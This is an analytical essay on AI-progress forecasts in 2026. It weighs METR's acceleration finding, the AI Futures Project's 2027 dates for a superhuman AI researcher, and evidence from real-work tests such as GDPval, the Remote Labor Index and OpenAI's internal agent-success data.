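For example, suppose efficiency used to triple every year and now improves 2.5 times as fast. After five months, methods will be about twice as efficient as they would have been on the old trend. If β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 0.5, keeping up the pace then takes √2 times as much research effort and therefore twice as much labour. The required labour speedup rises from about 6 at the start to about 12. Cotra's own estimate was about 10, and she thought substantially more or less was plausible.

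Cotra compared a tenfold speedup to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside. This is more than each researcher would gain from nine assistants, since a team of ten gets much less than ten times as much done as one person. She doubted that Anthropic could have achieved the same effect by hiring any number of people.

She wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. But by the same three steps, each further gain requires a larger labour speedup. If compute and efficiency once contributed equally to progress, going from twice the old pace to three times would require efficiency gains to come five times as fast as they used to. That would take a 25-fold labour speedup, even before allowing for scarcer ideas.

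### The AI Futures Project's new dates

Four days after Cotra's post, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's findings to estimate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They took 80% of the 0.9 by which the index had sped up, which is about 0.7, and added it to 1.

In August, their own model had given a probability of less than 4% to a speedup of 1.7 or more by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. They estimated that AI's contribution was now about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

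They then estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, using several methods:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that Anthropic's staff report, as an exponential | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in how much speedup each index point brings | July or December 2027 |
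| Tom Davidson's toy model of AI improving its own software | some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match a 1.7x speedup | February 2027 |

The straight-line extrapolation assumes that progress continues at its recent pace without accelerating again. It still gives 2027, because the recent pace is so much faster than the old one. Which of its two dates it gives depends on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the settings. Davidson's model instead assumes that AI can keep accelerating software progress without more chips, which is one of the main points in dispute.

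Most of the dates fall within a year of each other, but they are not independent, because nearly all of them start from the same year of data from the same company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, also extended Anthropic's automation data and concluded that AI could be close to fully automating the company's research by the end of 2027. Because he used the same evidence, his conclusion does not separately confirm the other dates.

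The February date comes from filtering thousands of runs of the AI Futures Model, each simulating a possible future with randomly drawn settings. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs in which AI's speedup in November 2026 matched 1.7, then looked at when the Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in them. These runs tend to have settings that make AI more useful to researchers, which also make later progress faster. When the group also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later because the speedup had grown more gradually in the remaining runs.

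Filtering is a reasonable way to update a model that is roughly right, but it is less reliable when the observation was very unlikely under the model. If fewer than 4% of runs reach the observed speedup, the result depends on the most extreme combinations of settings, which the forecasters had the least reason to examine closely. In the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. This fits poorly with METR's finding that AI could not yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of training, and with its staff's judgment that none of the AI-designed evaluations was useful.

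The authors did not adopt the February date, but they all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. These are large changes from earlier forecasts. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Lifland's median for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, was January 2030.

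Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and warned that there might be errors in the modelling. They looked for reasons why the measurement differed so much from their model's prediction, but reached no strong conclusions. One possibility is that the measurement is too high. If Anthropic's true pace was 1.3 times the old one, which METR would not have found surprising, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI's speedup was only 1.24. If the true pace was three times the old one and AI's share was the same, the speedup was 2.6. A forecast that starts from 1.7 is therefore very uncertain.

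### A lasting change or a single jump

Much of the apparent acceleration comes from Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new and larger family of Anthropic models. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the jump may be temporary, because Anthropic may have trained this model with more compute than its usual trend implies. If so, progress would slow after this model, though perhaps not all the way to its earlier pace.

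Over a single year, a one-time jump can look like a faster trend. Suppose progress continues at 15 points a year, but one model brings eight months of progress in two months. The extra six months are worth 7.5 points, so the year's total is 22.5 points, or 1.5 times the old rate. A forecaster who extended that rate would expect another 22.5 points the next year, but the actual gain would be 15.

The unreleased models are evidence against this explanation. One can argue from the public models alone that there was a single jump at Mythos and no other change, but rapid progress continues across the newer internal models. METR thought these models made a lasting change more plausible. METR's confidence about training compute would also weaken the case for a temporary jump if outsiders could see the evidence behind it.

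In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter dprkay re-plotted METR's chart in several ways. One version, with a jump at Mythos and then a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, fitted the points quite well. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to benefit from the new model raised the ratio to 1.69. Two of the unreleased models appeared to be versions of models that Anthropic had released, so the chart contains fewer independent data points than it seems to. The error bars are large, and dprkay thought the whole pattern might still be noise.

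Even after removing the jump, dprkay found that progress had sped up by more than 60%, and thought METR was probably right that the pace had recently reached about double. For most of 2026 it might have been nearer 1.5 times. But the chart includes so few models that a forecaster can't use it alone to tell a single faster trend from a jump plus a moderate acceleration, and the two give different dates.

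### One company's acceleration

When METR included models from all developers, the speedup fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's later progress look too fast, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow.

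Another LessWrong commenter, nostalgebraist, compared Anthropic's history with OpenAI's in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and then stayed steady. Anthropic's pace didn't change then, but it sped up in a very similar way in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, which were not good enough in 2024. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

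This is a strong objection to treating the break in late 2025 as the start of a feedback loop. METR partly agrees, since it also thinks other factors mattered then. It replies that AI has since become the main reason for the continued speed, but the evidence for this is among the material that Anthropic removed.

Future index scores could help show which explanation is right. If reinforcement learning caused a single change of pace, Anthropic's models should keep gaining about 29 points a year or slow down. If AI is increasingly speeding up the research, the yearly gain should keep rising through 2027.

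The cause matters less for the straight-line forecast of July or September 2027, because it needs only the present pace to continue. But the forecast uses points on an index of mostly checkable tasks to estimate research taste, and a model can gain many points without getting much better at deciding what to investigate.

If AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic, we would also expect a clear effect at a rival with models nearly as good. Grendel1209 (2026) argued in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's internal data, published later in November, did not show one. The two companies may use AI differently, but a feedback loop that appears at only one of them is a weaker basis for forecasting the whole field.

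### What staff say about their own speed

In October, Anthropic's employees reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. The figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

There are good reasons to be cautious about these speedup estimates. In May 2026 METR criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own research on how badly people judge such speedups. Anthropic's engineers were also producing eight times as much code as before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledged that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. When staff reported a fourfold speedup in April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called that figure very unlikely if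 it meant that AI was as useful as having everyone do everything four times as fast.

The forecasts depend only partly on these reports. METR's benchmark result does not use them, and Cotra reached about 10 without them. Of the AI Futures Project's methods, the one that relies most on self-reported speedups gives the latest date, mid-2028.

The agreement between Cotra's 10 and the staff's 12 is weaker support than it looks, because her estimate could easily have come out at 4 or 30. Her estimate also clashes with what careful observers believed shortly before. In August, Lifland and colleagues cited a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that AI was making research labour 1.7 times as fast. Running Cotra's steps in reverse converts this to efficiency gains 1.3 times as fast and overall progress about 1.15 times as fast. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026.

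A rise from 1.7 to 10 in under three months is hard to believe, because AI's contribution to the speed of labour would have had to double about every three weeks. More probably, Greenblatt's estimate was too low, AI's true share of the acceleration is below 80%, or both. METR's finding is a good reason to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher sooner than the August forecasts did, but a much weaker reason to forecast 2027 specifically.

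### The assumption that nobody slows down

All of the AI Futures Project's new dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If someone accepts a 50% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 on that assumption, but sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, their overall probability should be 35% (70% × 50%).

Several developments in 2026 could make the assumption wrong. In September, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed letting governments block risky training and requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic has said it would slow or pause only if its closest rivals verifiably did the same.

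Even short delays matter to forecasts this near, since two 90-day waits would push a milestone forecast for July 2027 to January 2028. Lifland and colleagues themselves called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If companies took that advice, 2027 could pass without a Superhuman AI Researcher, and the forecast would remain untested.

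## Testing forecasts against real work

Most of the evidence behind the 2027 dates comes from tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Clients and managers often can't say exactly what they want until they see it, and they judge the whole result. Several groups have therefore tested AI on work that someone had already paid a person to do. OpenAI and Google have also published evidence on how well agents do the work of the companies' own researchers.

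### Freelance projects and professional documents

For the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, mostly by buying finished work from freelancers on the website Upwork. Each project includes the client's brief, the files the client supplied and the work the freelancer delivered. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architectural drawings, product animations, video games, audio editing and data analysis. The researchers left out projects that involved physical work or talking to the client. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours.

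An agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six out of 240. Nearly half of the failures were poor work, and more than a third were incomplete. Claude Opus 4.5 raised the best score to 3.75% soon afterwards. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so these 2025 scores probably understate what the models of late 2026 can do.

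A month before the Remote Labor Index, OpenAI published *GDPval*, a test on which AI did much better. Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) chose 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The average task takes about seven hours. Other professionals in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a person's without knowing which was which.

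On a subset of 220 tasks, the judges rated Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the professional's 47.6% of the time. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

The length of the work explains part of the difference between 2.5% and 47.6%. An average Remote Labor Index project is about four times as long as an average GDPval task. An agent with a 47.6% chance of doing each task well enough would complete a project made up of four such tasks about 5% of the time. But the median project is only 1.6 times as long as the average GDPval task, and the same calculation gives about 30% for that length.

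Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the kind of work and the way people judge it. GDPval tasks mainly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models do well, and the task's author supplies the context. Many Remote Labor Index projects need specialised design software and good judgement about how the result looks or sounds. An agent may deliver a broken animation because it cannot properly watch what it has made.

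GDPval's scoring is also more lenient than the Remote Labor Index's. On GDPval, an AI can win a comparison with flawed work if the judge prefers it to the professional's. To pass on the Remote Labor Index, the AI has to deliver everything the client ordered at an acceptable standard. Two GDPval judges agreed with each other only about 71% of the time.

Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index measures the share of remote jobs that AI could do. The Remote Labor Index draws on freelance websites, which offer a lot of design and video work but little management. GDPval leaves out the conversations in which an employee learns what the task is. When OpenAI removed context from some of the prompts, GPT-5 did worse, partly because it had trouble working out what was required. In judging whether AI could be a drop-in remote worker, GDPval is better evidence about individual assignments, and the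 Remote Labor Index about completing a whole commission alone.

### Developers with and without AI

Both of these tests compare an AI's output with a person's, but an employer may care more about how much time AI saves its current staff. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) measured this for METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

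With AI, the tasks took 19% longer (95% interval, 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%. This mistake is a strong reason to distrust people's reports of their own speed, including the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported in October 2026.

The slowdown is less surprising because agents had performed more like newcomers than maintainers on METR's own code. An expert who knows the code can often make a change faster than they can explain it to such an agent and check the result. The trial is therefore weak evidence about people working on unfamiliar code, who have more to gain from an agent.

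METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's time.

METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Some developers refused to join the study, or kept certain tasks out of it, because they expected AI to help and did not want to risk having to work without it (*Progress Report*, 2026). If AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, the true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving falls to 17%.

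Statistical adjustments can't fully solve this, because METR has no measurements for the missing tasks and people. Developers had also started running several agents at once. Each task may then take longer even though the developer gets more done in a day, so timing individual tasks no longer measures productivity. METR concluded that recent models speed up developers, but that this kind of trial can no longer reliably show by how much.

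### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. It therefore already knew what a good result looked like, an advantage that the makers of most benchmarks lack. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports that no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre.

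Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% when graded by hand against the employee standard. A model can average 82% without passing a single task if every piece of work has a serious fault. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. A report with sound calculations can earn most of the marks but still need rewriting because its main point is missing.

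How useful such a draft is depends on how long it takes to repair, which an average score does not show. The draft saves most of a day if an experienced colleague can see the fault at once, but it may save no time if they have to repeat the analysis to find it.

Epoch AI is one small research group with demanding standards, so we can't use its pass mark to judge how the models would do at an ordinary company. The difference between the models may matter more. Fable and Astra are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index but 17 points apart on this work. A forecaster who uses the index to predict when AI can do a job could therefore be wrong about which company's model will do it first, and how much sooner.

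The models also rated their own output above better work by people, so a company that uses AI to judge AI's work may overrate it.

### The tasks OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI has more data on everyday use than any outside tester could collect. In November 2026 it published estimates of how often agents complete the tasks its researchers give them without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

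| Estimated time for a person | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Nobody timed people doing these tasks. For earlier results published in September, OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and to judge whether the agent had succeeded. It counted only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison, but the task lengths were still estimates. If the classifier consistently overestimates human times, the agents will seem able to do longer tasks than they can. Leaving out tasks with unclear outcomes could also raise or lower the success rate, depending on how often the agents succeeded at those tasks.

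The requirement that nobody intervene is strict. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), found that researchers had intervened at least once on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The total success rate on those tasks was therefore more than twice the unaided rate. An employer would not count every question from a new employee as a failure. But someone has to be available to answer an agent's questions, which limits how many agents one person can supervise.

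Changes in what researchers delegate also affect the trend. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, an increase in monitoring from 10% to 40% of the tasks would raise overall success from 30% to 47%, even if the agents had not improved. OpenAI found a notable increase in monitoring between January and August.

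Researchers may also give agents harder work as they come to trust them, which would hide some of the improvement. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston of OpenAI, Holtz of Columbia Business School and colleagues, provides evidence of this from outside the company. Among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the share who had given it at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold in the first half of 2026. A four-hour task in October may therefore be easier or harder than one in March, and we can't tell from the published figures which effect is larger.

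A fixed set of tasks would avoid this problem, but researchers would have to repeat old work. METR keeps its tasks fixed, which makes its trend easier to interpret but its tasks less like everyday work.

### The automated research intern

In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

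The definition doesn't specify a success rate. If the October figures follow the same S-shaped curve that METR uses, agents would complete a 16-hour task without help about 21% of the time. That rate supports the claim that agents *can* do such tasks, especially when a person directs them and chooses suitable ones, but it is far too low for an employer who wants to assign a two-day task and not check it until it is finished. OpenAI's statement is consistent with its task data only because the milestone is so loosely defined.

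Agents had become part of ordinary work. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human labour. Fewer researchers came to the sessions that several teams held to help with technical problems, and one team stopped its sessions so that it could work on other improvements. But high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities.

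By October, agents were running for 5.7 workdays per researcher each day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That figure measures activity, much of which may produce nothing useful. The researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". They said people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

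OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff. If team members are interchangeable, a team that does equally well with agents and 60% of its staff gets about 1.7 times as much work from each person (1 ÷ 0.6). That is far below both the twelvefold speedup reported by Anthropic's staff and the 5.7 workdays of running time. The question was hypothetical, and losing colleagues means losing judgement that agents can't replace. Even so, people may answer more carefully when asked what they would give up than when informally polled about speed.

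At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher's use of the agents would have cost $2,400 a day in October, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, and prices for a given ability tend to fall quickly. But an employer paying list prices today could not justify that much use for most remote jobs.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model published in October, found that AI was automating some parts of AI research, with people still involved, but found no significant acceleration of the research from end to end. By contrast, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace.

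### A gap of 33 times or more

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) used the data from OpenAI and Google to criticise forecasts based on METR's time horizons. He compared the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time inside each company with the length expected from benchmarks, which he calculated by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons.

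| Source of the expected 80% horizon | Times longer than OpenAI's | Times longer than Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Index scores of the models the companies used | 33 | 41 |
| Index score of the best model on 1 September 2026 | 133 | 177 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |

The expected horizon for the best model is 26.7 hours. Dividing this by the ratios in the same row gives about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. OpenAI's published success rates support a figure of this size. A curve through the two October results reaches 80% at about 16 minutes, though that is well below the two-hour tasks where the data begin.

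Naam attributes the gap to tasks that a program can score being unusually tidy. He doesn't accuse the forecasters of carelessness, since they had little data from real work when they built their models. But he thinks they should now abandon the projections, because the gap is too large to ignore and is still growing.

The conversion from index scores is the weakest part of the comparison for the best model. METR's November results imply an 80% horizon of about eight hours, if it is still a fifth of the 50% horizon. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the 80% horizon would have been about five hours at the start of September. Naam's 26.7 hours is more than five times that, and well above the 16 hours beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable. Using five hours instead of 26.7 lowers the ratio for OpenAI from 133 to about 25.

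The figure of 33 is better supported. If OpenAI's internal horizon was about 12 minutes in that comparison too, its models' expected horizon was about 6.6 hours. This is close to what METR's results imply, so most of the gap probably does not come from the index.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic is ahead of the companies in Naam's data. Its models often set the record on METR's chart, and they did better than OpenAI's on Epoch AI's staff tasks. In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic counts Claude as leading when it completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises, and Claude itself gave some of the ratings. The Rundown AI points out that this measure differs from OpenAI's, so we can't use it to calculate a horizon.

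Anthropic's lead could explain some of the difference between 33 and 133, but not the 33 itself, which compares OpenAI's agents with what benchmarks predict for OpenAI's models. Naam called on Anthropic to publish the same kind of data, which would show whether its agents also do much worse on ordinary work.

### Tasks that nobody could finish

Some tasks people give to agents are impossible because a file is missing, the idea being tested doesn't work, or the researcher left out something essential. METR checks that people can complete its tasks, but a busy researcher doesn't do this before giving a task to an agent.

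A small share of impossible tasks can greatly shorten an agent's 80% horizon. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all requests, the agent must succeed at 94% of the possible ones (0.8 ÷ 0.85). If its 80% horizon on possible tasks is a fifth of its 50% horizon, its 94% horizon is a twenty-fifth. The measured 80% horizon is therefore a fifth as long as it would be if every task were possible. If 20% of requests were impossible, even a nearly perfect agent would never reach 80%.

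At that rate, accounting for impossible tasks would reduce a 33-fold gap to between six- and seven-fold. Tasks on which researchers stepped in could explain some of the remaining gap, because OpenAI does not count them as unaided successes.

Nobody has measured how often a colleague would succeed with the same message and no chance to reply. If people also failed at 15% of these requests, it would be unfair to count that part of the gap against AI. But agents' trouble with vague instructions is a real weakness if a person could have worked out what the researcher meant, since employees spend much of their time interpreting such instructions. The results from Epoch AI and the Remote Labor Index suggest that a large gap would remain on requests that people can complete.

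### A delay or a slower trend

The effect on a forecast depends on whether the gap stays the same size. If horizons on real work are always 33 times shorter but double as often as those on benchmarks, real work reaches each length later by

doubling time × log₂ 33 ≈ doubling time × 5.04

With a doubling time of four months, a 33-fold gap means a delay of about 20 months, and Google's 41-fold gap means 21 months. At METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, the 33-fold gap would mean a delay of almost three years.

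Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the benchmarks or *AI 2027* would predict. The success rates for March and October allow a rough check. The table fits METR's kind of curve to the two results for each month, treating the bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Doubling time |
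|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 hours | 8 hours | 3.5 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

On this calculation, the 80% horizon has grown slowly, as Naam says, but the 30% horizon has grown as fast as METR's and the 50% horizon only a little more slowly. Agents have become much better at completing long tasks some of the time, but not much more dependable on short ones.

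The 80% row is also the least certain, because it depends on extending the curve far below two hours. Impossible tasks distort it further. If 15% of requests were impossible in both months, the 80% horizon on the possible ones rose from about 17 minutes to about 33, a doubling time of roughly seven months instead of 19. Nobody has checked what share of requests was impossible.

These differences become very large when we project them to long tasks. Starting from 12 minutes on 1 September 2026, agents would need 9.7 doublings to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a working month:

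| Doubling time on real work | 80% horizon reaches a working month |
|---|---|
| 4 months | November 2029 |
| 7 months | April 2032 |
| 19 months | early 2042 |

On METR's tasks, the recent trend reaches the same milestone in March 2028. The first row shows the 20-month delay, and the last row is close to the multi-decade forecasts that Erdil and others have defended.

A delay of a few years fits the evidence better than a delay of fourteen years. The slowest trend depends on the 80% figure alone, while the results closest to the actual data show rapid growth. But changes in delegation could have inflated that growth, and seven months is a short period to project several years from. Kinniment and colleagues say the capabilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly but getting harder to measure, so better benchmarks may not settle the question soon.

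OpenAI could learn more by giving each new model a random sample of old requests, including ones that earlier agents failed, and having people try some of them under the same conditions. This would show whether agents had improved or requests had become easier, and how many tasks were impossible. For forecasts about 99% of remote jobs, results on the hardest kinds of work would matter most. A company would still need an engineer if its agent monitored training runs well but wrote usable code for running models only a quarter of the time.
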